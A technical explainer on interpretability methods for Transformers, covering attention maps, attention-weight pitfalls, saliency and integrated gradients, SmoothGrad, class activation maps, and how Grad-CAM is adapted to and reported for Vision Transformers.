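# Explaining Transformers through attention: methods for text and images, and how they compare with saliency and class activation maps

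## What self-attention computes and what an explanation should show

A Transformer is a neural network that splits its input into pieces, represents each piece as a vector, and updates each vector in every layer with information from the others. Self-attention is the operation that moves this information. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation, and it has since become the standard architecture for language models and a common one for image recognition.

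For every input, self-attention also produces a table of numbers showing how much each piece draws on each other piece. The table is an obvious first place to look for why a model judged a film review negative, or which part of a photograph led to the answer "zebra". Vaswani and colleagues wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed examples from their translation model in which parts of the network seemed to follow the structure of the sentence. Whether the table can explain a model's answer depends on what the rest of the network does with the numbers.

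### Tokens and embeddings

A transformer processes its input as tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. For images, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of H × W pixels cut into patches of P × P pixels becomes HW/P² tokens, so a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches becomes 196 tokens.

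Each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of fixed length. A text model looks up the embedding in a learned table, while ViT computes it by multiplying the patch's raw pixel values by a learned matrix. Self-attention on its own ignores token order, so both add a vector to the embedding that encodes the token's position.

ViT also adds a classification token (CLS in most papers) in front of the patches. It starts as the same learned vector for every picture, and the classifier uses only its final state. Since the token doesn't represent a patch, it can get information about the picture only through attention, so its attention weights are the natural ones to inspect in a classifier. A language model that generates text usually has no such token. It predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, so the attention weights at that position are the natural ones to inspect.

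### Queries, keys and values

Within a layer, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value vector. Queries and keys serve only to set the weights. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the score determines how much of the second token's value vector goes into the first token's update. With the queries, keys and value vectors of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the step takes one line:

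$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Here d is the number of components in a query or key. Softmax works on each row separately. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so every entry lies between 0 and 1 and each row sums to 1. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, the raw scores would typically be around 8 in size, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, leaving almost no gradient for training.

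The matrix A is the attention map, and its entries are the attention weights. The weights in row i sum to 1, and row i of O is the weighted average of all the tokens' value vectors, including token i's own. The map need not be symmetric. For example, a subject may have a large weight in its verb's row while the verb has almost no weight in the subject's row. Columns have no fixed sum, so a single token can receive a large weight in every row.

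A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original Transformer had eight heads per layer, with d = 64 in each. The smallest standard ViT has twelve layers of twelve heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for one image. With 196 patches and the classification token, each map holds 197 × 197 weights, and all 144 maps together hold about 5.6 million. Every heatmap made from these maps therefore involves choosing among them or averaging them.

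The layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by another learned matrix. It then adds the result to the token's previous vector through a residual connection, so the token keeps its earlier content and gains the mixture. Next, a feed-forward layer, made up of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function in between, processes each token separately with the same parameters. A second residual connection adds that output too. Both steps also include layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. The next layer repeats the whole process on the new vectors.

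### Linking distant inputs

In a sentence that begins "The key to the cabinets", the verb must be "is" rather than "are" because the subject is "key", even though the nearest noun is plural. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used such sentences to build a test in which a model receives the words before the verb and has to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. They call a noun like "cabinets" an agreement attractor. Their model was a recurrent network, which takes in words one at a time and carries everything forward in a single state. For singular subjects, its error rate was 0.4% when no noun came between the subject and the verb, and 6.5% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor.

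In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small Transformer with six layers of eight heads each on the same data, and it reached 96% accuracy. They chose the task because it is clear which word should matter, since drawing on "key" helps the prediction and drawing on "cabinets" doesn't. The position that predicts the verb can take up the value vector of "key" directly, within one layer, however many words lie between them, because the formula for A contains no term for distance.

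A convolution, by contrast, slides a small filter along the input and computes each output from the few neighbours under the filter. A filter three tokens wide reaches one token to either side, so information from a word ten places back needs ten layers to arrive. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that connecting all pairs among n positions takes on the order of n/k layers for a filter of width k, or log_k(n) if the filters have gaps that widen with depth. Image networks need fewer layers because they shrink the picture between layers, but they still rely on depth to connect distant regions. Attention connects every pair of tokens in one layer, but the number of attention weights it must compute grows with the square of the number of tokens.

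A Transformer can link distant inputs in its first layer, and measurements on ViT show that some heads do. For each head, Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged the distance in the image between a patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by A. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended across most of the image, while others attended mainly to nearby patches. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) reports the same mixture in the lowest layers and only long-distance heads in the highest. It also reports that local heads depend on the amount of training data. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, did not learn to attend locally in their early layers, and they classified images less accurately. A convolutional network doesn't have to learn locality because it is built into the architecture.

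The other difference, which matters more for explanation, is that attention weights depend on the input. A convolution filter stays fixed after training, so it multiplies "the pixel to the left" by the same number everywhere in every picture. In a Transformer, only the matrices that produce queries, keys and values stay fixed. The weights in A are computed from the tokens, so replacing the word "key" with "keys" changes them. Because an attention map belongs to one input, it is a candidate for explaining one prediction. Convolution filters are the same for every input, so explanation methods for convolutional networks have to start from activations and gradients.

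Studies of subject-verb agreement in language models found that attention does roughly what the example suggests. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) traces the subject's number through a Gemma model by swapping internal activations between runs and observing how the prediction changes. One head in layer 13 writes "singular" or "plural" into the vector at the last position, and neurons in later feed-forward layers read that signal and promote the matching verb form. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports the same two steps in Pythia-1b, again with a single head moving the number. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes heads in which verb positions attend strongly to the subject, but this is weaker evidence because it rests on reading heatmaps by eye, and the paper itself treats it as inconclusive. The Gemma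 and Pythia results also show that an attention map can at best show the number being moved, and contains nothing about the neurons that use it to produce the verb.

### A head with three tokens

Attention weight and contribution can differ even within one head. Suppose a token's scaled scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, and each value vector has only one component, so it is a plain number.

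| | Score | Attention weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.489 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 |

The weights are e² = 7.389, e¹ = 2.718 and e⁰ = 1, each divided by their sum, 11.107. The output, 0.466, is the sum of the last column. Token 1 receives two thirds of the attention but contributes the least in absolute size. Nearly all of the output comes from Token 2. Token 3 lowers the output, which can't be seen from the attention weights because they are never negative.

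Real value vectors have dozens of components, and their length takes the place of the single number. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in BERT, a widely used text model. The token separating two passages receives very large weights but contributes little to the sum because its transformed value vectors are so short. Attention weights can be corrected to include the value vectors, using little more than what the head has already computed.

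### What the attention map leaves out

An attention map omits the value vectors and the residual connection, and the second omission is probably the bigger one. The map shows only the mixture that a head adds to a token, while the residual connection carries forward what the token already contained. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the output of each attention block exactly into a part from the token itself and a part from all other tokens, and compares their lengths. Judged by attention weights alone, other tokens supply 97% of the output in BERT-base, averaged over tokens and layers. When value vectors, the residual connection and normalization are included, the average falls to 19%, with individual cases ranging from 1% to 61%. For RoBERTa-base, the average falls from 96% to 16%.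 So when a map suggests that a token's output comes almost entirely from other tokens, the attention block has usually changed the token only modestly.

Raghu and colleagues compared the length of the vector on ViT's residual path with the length of the vector each layer adds, and found that the balance shifts with depth. In the first half of the network, the classification token comes mostly from the residual path, while the layers change the patch tokens more. In the second half, this reverses. A map of the classification token's attention weights in an early layer therefore describes a step that changes that token fairly little.

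The attention map leaves out the feed-forward layers, where the agreement studies show that a lot can happen. It also leaves out later layers. A large weight in layer 3 matters for the prediction only if a later part of the model uses the information it brought in.

Earlier layers also make attention weights harder to interpret. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "key" mixes information from "key" and its neighbours, so a weight of 0.6 on that position in layer 5 is a weight on the mixture. Abnar and Zuidema consider attention weights unreliable as explanations for this reason. The extent of the mixing is partly an empirical question. In BERT, other tokens supply only a small share of each position's vector, so attention weights exaggerate the exchange between tokens, and each position retains its own word for longer than the weights would suggest.

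Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores. That seems fair as a description of what an attention map contains, but finding out how often the map misleads in practice takes experiments. The map is also incomplete for some recent models. *Jevidence* (2026) notes that Qwen models include linear-attention layers, which have no attention weights to inspect or block.

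### Attribution, and what makes one good

An attribution gives each input token or pixel a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write it as a vector φ(f, x), with one number for each feature of the input x to the model f. They stress that every method for computing this vector rests on assumptions, for instance about what it means for a feature to be absent. Drawing the scores over the sentence or picture produces a heatmap.

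The choice of output to explain matters when a picture contains both a cat and a dog. A class-specific method produces a heatmap that changes with the class being explained, highlighting the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog". Chefer and colleagues observe that many computer vision methods produce much the same heatmap for every class. A raw attention map is identical for every class because the model computes attention weights before it scores any class.

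An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two separate. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a plural verb after "the key to the cabinets" because it relied on "cabinets". A heatmap that highlights "key" would be plausible to readers who know grammar but unfaithful. A faithful heatmap would highlight "cabinets", which looks odd but is useful because it shows the model's error.

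Their warning also applies to user studies. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They worry most about a judge reading a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and someone can always find a counterexample. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, and adds usefulness to the reader as a separate quality.

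Nobody can observe directly what a model used, so tests of faithfulness intervene on the input. The leave-one-out score of a token is the change in the output when that token alone is missing. For language models the output is often the log-probability of a response, as in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026):

$$s_i = \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{input}) - \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{input without token } i)$$

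A positive score means that the token supported the response. Computing exact scores for n tokens takes n runs of the model on shortened inputs, plus one on the full input. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the scores at once. The number of runs it needs depends on the tolerated error, not on n, provided that the model's output changes smoothly enough as tokens are partially removed.

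Even a token's contribution needs careful interpretation. In the three-token head, we can also calculate a leave-one-out score by deleting one token, reapplying softmax to the other two, and subtracting the new output from the original 0.466. The scores are −0.727 for Token 1, 0.497 for Token 2 and −0.145 for Token 3. Token 1 contributed almost nothing to the sum, but its leave-one-out score is the largest in magnitude and has the opposite sign to its contribution. Removing it frees two thirds of the attention, most of which goes to Token 2, which has a large value. Both calculations are correct, but they measure a token's importance differently, because the contribution holds the attention weights fixed while the leave-one-out score lets them readjust.

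A masking test evaluates a whole heatmap instead of a single token. It removes inputs in the order the heatmap ranks them and measures how fast the prediction degrades. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should degrade early. A second version keeps only the top-ranked inputs and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. Sun gives the usual names for the two versions, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and cautions that text with many words removed may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

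## Saliency and class activation maps, and what changes when they are applied to Transformers

Many people who need to explain a Transformer still start with heatmap methods that researchers had used on convolutional networks for years before Transformers reached image recognition. Saliency maps measure how the class score responds to changes in the input. They need only a model with gradients, so they run on a Transformer unchanged. Class activation maps combine the outputs of a late convolutional layer and rely on those outputs being arranged like the image. A Transformer has no such layer, so anyone who applies a class activation method to one has to choose a substitute.

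### Input gradients

Suppose a model gives class c the score S_c(x) on input x, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model were linear, the size of each weight would show how much the matching pixel matters. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this idea over to deep networks by approximating the network with a linear function near one particular image x₀:

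$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Each component of w is the rate at which the score changes with one colour value of one pixel. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients for training, computes all the components in a single backward pass. Taking the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels then gives one number per pixel, and the result is usually called a saliency map.

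They used the class score rather than the class probability. In a related experiment, where they generated images to maximize a class, they explained that the probability of a class can also rise because the scores of other classes fall. The same choice arises with Transformers.

A saliency map uses the gradient of the score to show which pixels would change the score most if altered slightly. This differs from how much each pixel contributed. As a result, the gradient can be zero for an input that mattered a great deal, and the maps look noisy. Integrated gradients address the zero gradients, and SmoothGrad addresses the noise.

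### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how a zero gradient can hide an input's importance, using the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there as x increases further. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map gives x no importance, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

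Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the line runs through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all inputs sum to S_c(x) − S_c(x′), a property called completeness.

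A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the difference between the two outputs, so one can check their total and add points if it doesn't match.

But completeness doesn't determine how to divide the credit. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the variables could be switched on, gives x₁ and x₂ ½ each. Both answers sum to 1, as completeness requires, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

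The baseline also limits which pixels can receive attribution. Because of the factor (x_i − x′_i), any pixel equal to its baseline value gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get no attribution, even if the model recognized a black ball by its color.

### SmoothGrad

Raw saliency maps are often speckled with bright pixels that have no visible connection to the object. The network may really rely on these pixels, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest in *SmoothGrad* that the speckles could instead appear because the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes in the input. They gradually added noise too faint to see to an image and tracked one pixel's gradient. The gradient changed considerably, although the model classified every version of the image correctly.

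If a gradient varies that much between indistinguishable pictures, its average over a neighbourhood should be more informative than its value at one point. SmoothGrad therefore computes a saliency map for each of n noisy copies and averages them:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here M_c is the map for a single image. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking results with σ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They visually inspected 200 images and judged SmoothGrad more coherent than raw gradients or integrated gradients. That supports calling the maps more plausible, but it leaves open whether they are more faithful, since the noise in the raw map might have accurately reflected the model's behavior.

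The same paper shows how much a heatmap depends on display choices. A few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map looks almost black unless the values are capped, for instance at the 99th percentile. Gradients are positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one, so taking the absolute value gave clearer maps for natural photographs. For handwritten digits, which are always white, the sign was useful.

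All these procedures use the model's gradients, so they apply to a Vision Transformer exactly as they do to a convolutional network. The gradient runs through the value vectors, residual connections and feed-forward layers that an attention map leaves out. For text, one takes gradients with respect to the embeddings and combines the components into one score per token. Integrated gradients commonly uses the zero vector as its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for, and found that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

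### Class activation maps

A convolutional network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps. Each is a small grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each location. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) noticed that these grids can be turned into a heatmap without gradients if the network averages each feature map over all locations and feeds the averages directly into a linear classifier.

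Let A^k_ij be the value of feature map k at location (i, j), Z the number of locations and w_k^c the classifier's weight from map k to class c. The score is then

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The score is computed from the feature maps using only addition and multiplication by constants, so the order of the two sums can be swapped. The score then exactly equals a sum with one term per location, and these terms form the class activation map (CAM). A bias in the classifier would add a constant that belongs to no location, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it hardly affected classification accuracy.

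For example, suppose each feature map is a two-by-two grid, and the weights for "cat" are 3 for feature map 1 and −1 for feature map 2.

| Location | Map 1 | Map 2 | Share of the score, (3 × map 1 − map 2) / 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Average (maps) or sum (shares) | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

The classifier receives only the two averages and computes 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2, which is also the sum of the last column. The maps are class-specific because each class has its own weights. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

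The split is exact over the locations of the last feature maps, but not over pixels. The maps typically have 14 × 14 locations, and the value at each location depends on a much larger region of the image than the cell it is drawn on. Enlarging the map to the size of the image therefore gives only a reasonable guess about where the evidence lay.

CAM also restricts the architecture, because it doesn't allow nonlinear layers between the feature maps and the scores. Many networks of the time had several such layers. Removing them and retraining the networks lowered accuracy by 1–2 percentage points in most cases, but the resulting maps located objects better than saliency maps did. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region for each of the five most likely classes. With GoogLeNet, a standard network, none of the five boxes was correct for 43% of the images, compared with 51%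 when the boxes came from input gradients.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction on the architecture. If no single classifier weight connects feature map k to class c, the gradient can replace it. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over all locations of the map and uses the average as the weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

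On a network built for CAM, this gives the same weights up to a constant. The score is (1/Z) Σ w_k^c A^k_ij, so its derivative with respect to A^k_ij is w_k^c/Z at every location, and so is the average of those derivatives. In the example above, the weights would be ¾ and −¼, and the map before the ReLU would match the last column of the table exactly.

With nonlinear layers on top, the gradient generally varies by location and describes the score only near the current activations. Averaging the gradient discards the variation, and the map no longer adds up to the score. The ReLU alone would also break the sum, because it sets to zero the locations that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative values often belong to other objects in the picture. Without it, their error in locating the top predicted class rose from 60% to 75%.

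Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because it combines recognizable object parts with a spatial layout. Maps from progressively earlier layers located the object less accurately. On VGG-16, a standard network, Grad-CAM located the top predicted class slightly better than CAM (56.5% error against 57.2%) and clearly better than input gradients (61.1%). CAM had lower error when any of the top five predictions could count, but it required modifying the network, which reduced classification accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

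These figures measure overlap with the object, which isn't the same as faithfulness. If a model uses the leaf to recognize the butterfly sitting on it, a faithful map would include the leaf and score badly. Selvaraju and colleagues also used maps to find a flaw in a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses, which relied on faces and hairstyles. After they balanced the training images, the retrained model relied on features such as white coats and stethoscopes and did better on a balanced test.

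*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on class activation mapping methods and describes most of the methods with one formula, a weighted sum of feature maps followed by a function such as ReLU. These methods differ mainly in how they compute the weights. For example, Score-CAM masks the input with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as the weight, while Ablation-CAM removes each map and measures the effect. Both avoid gradients, which can vanish or saturate in Grad-CAM as in saliency maps, but they require many more runs of the model.

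### Applying Grad-CAM to a Vision Transformer

Grad-CAM needs a tensor (an array of numbers) with one axis for location and another for learned patterns. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six candidates in a Transformer block. The table below gives their sizes in ViT-B/16, the twelve-layer ViT with 16 × 16 patches. The last column follows from how the final block feeds the classifier.

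| Tensor | Size | Gradient at the patch tokens in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized tokens entering attention | 197 × 768 | Generally nonzero |
| Attention maps | 197 × 197 per head | Nonzero only in the [CLS] row |
| Weighted averages of value vectors | 197 × 64 per head | Zero |
| Normalized tokens entering the feed-forward layer | 197 × 768 | Zero |
| Output of the feed-forward layer | 197 × 768 | Zero |
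| Output of the whole block | 197 × 768 | Zero |

For attention maps, heads replace feature maps. Some methods multiply each attention weight by its own gradient, which differs from Grad-CAM's calculation. For the other tensors, the procedure stays close to the original Grad-CAM. Let F be the chosen tensor, with row 0 for [CLS] and rows 1 to n for the patches.

1. Choose a block and a tensor, run the image through the model, and store F.
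2. Choose the output to explain, usually the score of one class before softmax, and compute its gradient with respect to F.
3. Reduce the gradient to one weight per component k. One option averages over the patches and the other takes the gradient at [CLS] alone:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F_{ik}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F_{0k}}$$

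4. Drop the [CLS] row, which has no place in the picture, and compute ReLU(Σ_k α_k F_ik) for each patch i.
5. Arrange the n scores in a grid. ViT numbers its patches row by row, so for a 224 × 224 image the first 14 scores form the top row, the next 14 the second row, and so on.
6. Rescale the grid to values between 0 and 1, and enlarge it to the size of the image, either smoothly or in blocks.

The rescaling in step 6 subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so even a map with almost no signal appears in full contrast. Readers therefore can't tell from the colours of two heatmaps which picture contained more evidence for its class.

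When a tensor is split by head, one also has to choose whether to sum the heads before or after applying the ReLU. If a patch's value is 3 in one head and −2 in another, its score is 1 with the heads summed first and 3 with the ReLU applied first.

### Why the last layer can come out blank

In a convolutional network, Grad-CAM is usually applied to the last convolutional layer. Applying it to the output of the last block fails in a ViT that classifies from [CLS], because the class scores don't depend on the final states of the 196 patches. The gradients at those patches are therefore zero. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to get a weight for each component, so every weight is zero and the map is empty.

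The zeros extend back into the last block as far as the output of attention. The feed-forward layer that follows processes each token separately, so later changes to a patch cannot affect [CLS]. But the patches entering attention still provide the key and value vectors from which [CLS] computes its update, and the gradient reaches them through both. The normalized tokens entering attention are therefore a workable choice even in the last block. The library pytorch-grad-cam uses this type of tensor, as do many published studies.

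Taking the weights from the [CLS] gradient also avoids the zeros, but it assumes that each vector component means much the same in [CLS] as in the patches. This is because the weights describe how the class score depends on [CLS] but are applied to the patch vectors. A ViT that averages its final patch tokens instead of reading [CLS] doesn't have the problem. If a linear classifier directly follows the average, the derivation of CAM holds exactly, with tokens in place of locations.

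### Does a token still belong to its patch?

Step 5 assumes that the vector in row 30 of F still describes the 30th patch. A convolution guarantees something like this because each of its outputs depends on a limited neighbourhood. Self-attention doesn't, because it mixes tokens in every block, and after several blocks the 30th token may contain information from anywhere in the image. A bright cell in the heatmap then shows where the model stored the information, not necessarily where it came from. Wall and colleagues consider this a reason to expect weaker localization from deeper layers.

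In practice, patch representations in Vision Transformers stay more local than the architecture would suggest. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, plotted how strongly individual components of ViT-B/16 respond at each patch. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, one component in layer 5 responded to almost all the gravel patches and to none containing the lizard. They found similarly local patterns in deep layers, up to the last block, which the residual connection makes possible.

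Unlike the earlier blocks, the last block appears to spread information about the whole image to every token. Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier trained on [CLS] and applied it, without retraining, to the final state of one patch at a time. Its accuracy on the ImageNet validation set was 84.2% with [CLS], 75.8% on average with a single patch, and 80.2% with the best patch position. A patch of empty sky could hardly be classified as "zebra" from its own content. Ghiasi and colleagues compare the block to a learned version of average pooling.

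At the output of the last block, then, the gradients at the patches are zero, and the patches would differ little even with weights from [CLS]. Both problems are less severe for the tokens entering the last attention step, which is a better reason to use them than convention. This argument rests mainly on one model, though, and a ViT trained differently might preserve location less well.

### How researchers report Grad-CAM on Transformers

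Few people who publish such heatmaps explain which of these choices they made. In April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and Vision Transformers. They kept about 550 that were available from two repositories of conference papers (CVF Open Access and the NeurIPS Proceedings) or the journal *IEEE Access*. They screened these by hand, read the 175 that had applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a Transformer, and sorted them by how they supported the method.

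| What the paper offers in support of its method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cites only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Justifies an adaptation to Transformers, or cites one as its method | 26 | 15% |
| Cites work containing an adaptation, without stating that it used it | 18 | 10% |
| Cites only the pytorch-grad-cam code | 17 | 10% |
| Cites no earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

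Grad-CAM has been adapted to Transformers in different ways, so a comparison with "Grad-CAM" on a Transformer is a comparison with one version of it. Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 describe a distinct adaptation and 13 adopt somebody else's. Several of the 13 distinct adaptations are described without the exact tensor or the way heads are combined. Eight papers used the most widely adopted version, which came from ALBEF, a model that matches images with text. Three used the version by Chefer and colleagues, who had included Grad-CAM as a comparison for their own method. Their version treats the [CLS] row of the last attention layer as the feature map, a choice they described simply as the best way they had found.

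Wall and colleagues ran ViT-B/16 on a photograph of a terrier, which the model classified correctly, and varied the layer, tensor and weighting used to make the map. They count well over 100 plausible maps for this one model. Twelve layers, six tensors and two weightings give 144, and the plain [CLS] attention of each layer adds twelve more. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost like a negative of the dog. Middle layers often gave more convincing maps than the last layer, where some were nearly blank. An author who tries several settings and prints the most convincing map can make nearly any model appear to focus on the right part of the image, perhaps without intending to.

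The audit covers only a few publishers, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere, such as in medical journals. It also counts Swin Transformers and other designs that keep a grid of features and average it at the end, and adapting the original Grad-CAM to those designs takes a much smaller change. Because the audit examines only what papers document, a paper that cites only the original method may still have used a sensible tensor. The terrier maps show that the settings disagree, but not which of them is faithful.

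Of the 175 papers, 135 used the heatmap only as an illustration, so an unreported setting affects little beyond a figure. Another 23 used it as part of a method, for instance to choose which patches to mask or where to begin a segmentation, and 17 used it for quantitative analysis. In those 40 papers, an unreported setting can change the results.

### What a reproducible map requires

According to Wall and colleagues, researchers have to report which tensor and layer they used, which output's gradient they took, how they treated [CLS] and other tokens with no position in the image, how they combined gradients and heads, and how they mapped token scores back to the image. A sentence or two is enough, as in this example for a ViT-B/16: "We used the normalized tokens entering attention in block 12 and the gradient of the pre-softmax score for 'zebra', averaged over the 196 patch tokens. We dropped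 [CLS], applied ReLU after summing over components, arranged the scores row by row in a 14 × 14 grid, rescaled them to between 0 and 1, and enlarged the grid bilinearly."

The map changes depending on whether the gradient is taken from the class score before or after softmax. With the score before softmax, a region that supports "zebra" and "horse" equally can still be highlighted for "zebra". A method for CLIP, another model that matches images with text, takes the gradient after softmax, so that a region is highlighted only if it supports the target class more than the alternatives.

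The original Grad-CAM paper doesn't give these details for a Transformer, and citing a code library gives them only if the report also states the settings. The conclusion should also match the tensor used to build the map. A map built from patch tokens shows which features in those tokens the class score responds to, while a map built from attention weights concerns how [CLS] takes information from the patches.

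Even a complete description of how a heatmap was made doesn't show how many other maps the researchers looked at first. If the heatmap is meant as evidence, readers also need to know whether the researchers chose the settings in advance and used the same ones for every image.

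## Extracting and reading the attention map of one head

Making an attention map for one head involves fewer decisions than making a Grad-CAM heatmap, because it requires no gradient or target class. One runs the input through the model, copies the head's attention weights, and draws a row of them over the text or image. The map is still easy to misread, because many heads put most of their weight on tokens that have little to do with the input's content.

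### Getting the weights

Fast attention code often doesn't store the attention map. FlashAttention, a common implementation, computes the map in small blocks, adds each block's contribution to the output and discards the block, which saves time and memory. One way to get the weights is to switch to a slower implementation that stores the whole map. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, this means loading the model with "eager" attention and setting it to return the attention weights. Another way is to record the queries and keys and recompute the softmax from them, using the same mask and position encoding as the model.

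Storing every attention map is practical for a ViT but not for a language model processing long text. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 maps. For 8,000 tokens, these contain about 65 billion attention weights, which take up 131 gigabytes at two bytes each. A single row from every head takes 16 megabytes, so it is better to choose the row before storing anything.

In the last layer, only the row for the token the model predicts from affects the prediction. This token is [CLS] in many classifiers and the last position in a language model. In earlier layers, every row can matter, because later layers may pass information from any token to that one.

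There is no standard way to choose the layer and head, though many papers use the last layer for images. Picking the most sensible-looking of 144 maps reveals little about how the model made its prediction, because the prediction may not depend on that head. Picking Grad-CAM maps by appearance is equally uninformative.

### From tokens to words and patches

Text models often split a word into several tokens, but readers want one score per word. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) adds up the weights that a split word's tokens receive and averages the weights that they give. If "cabinets" is split into two tokens that receive 0.10 and 0.15 from the verb, the word receives 0.25. Each word's row still sums to 1 under this rule.

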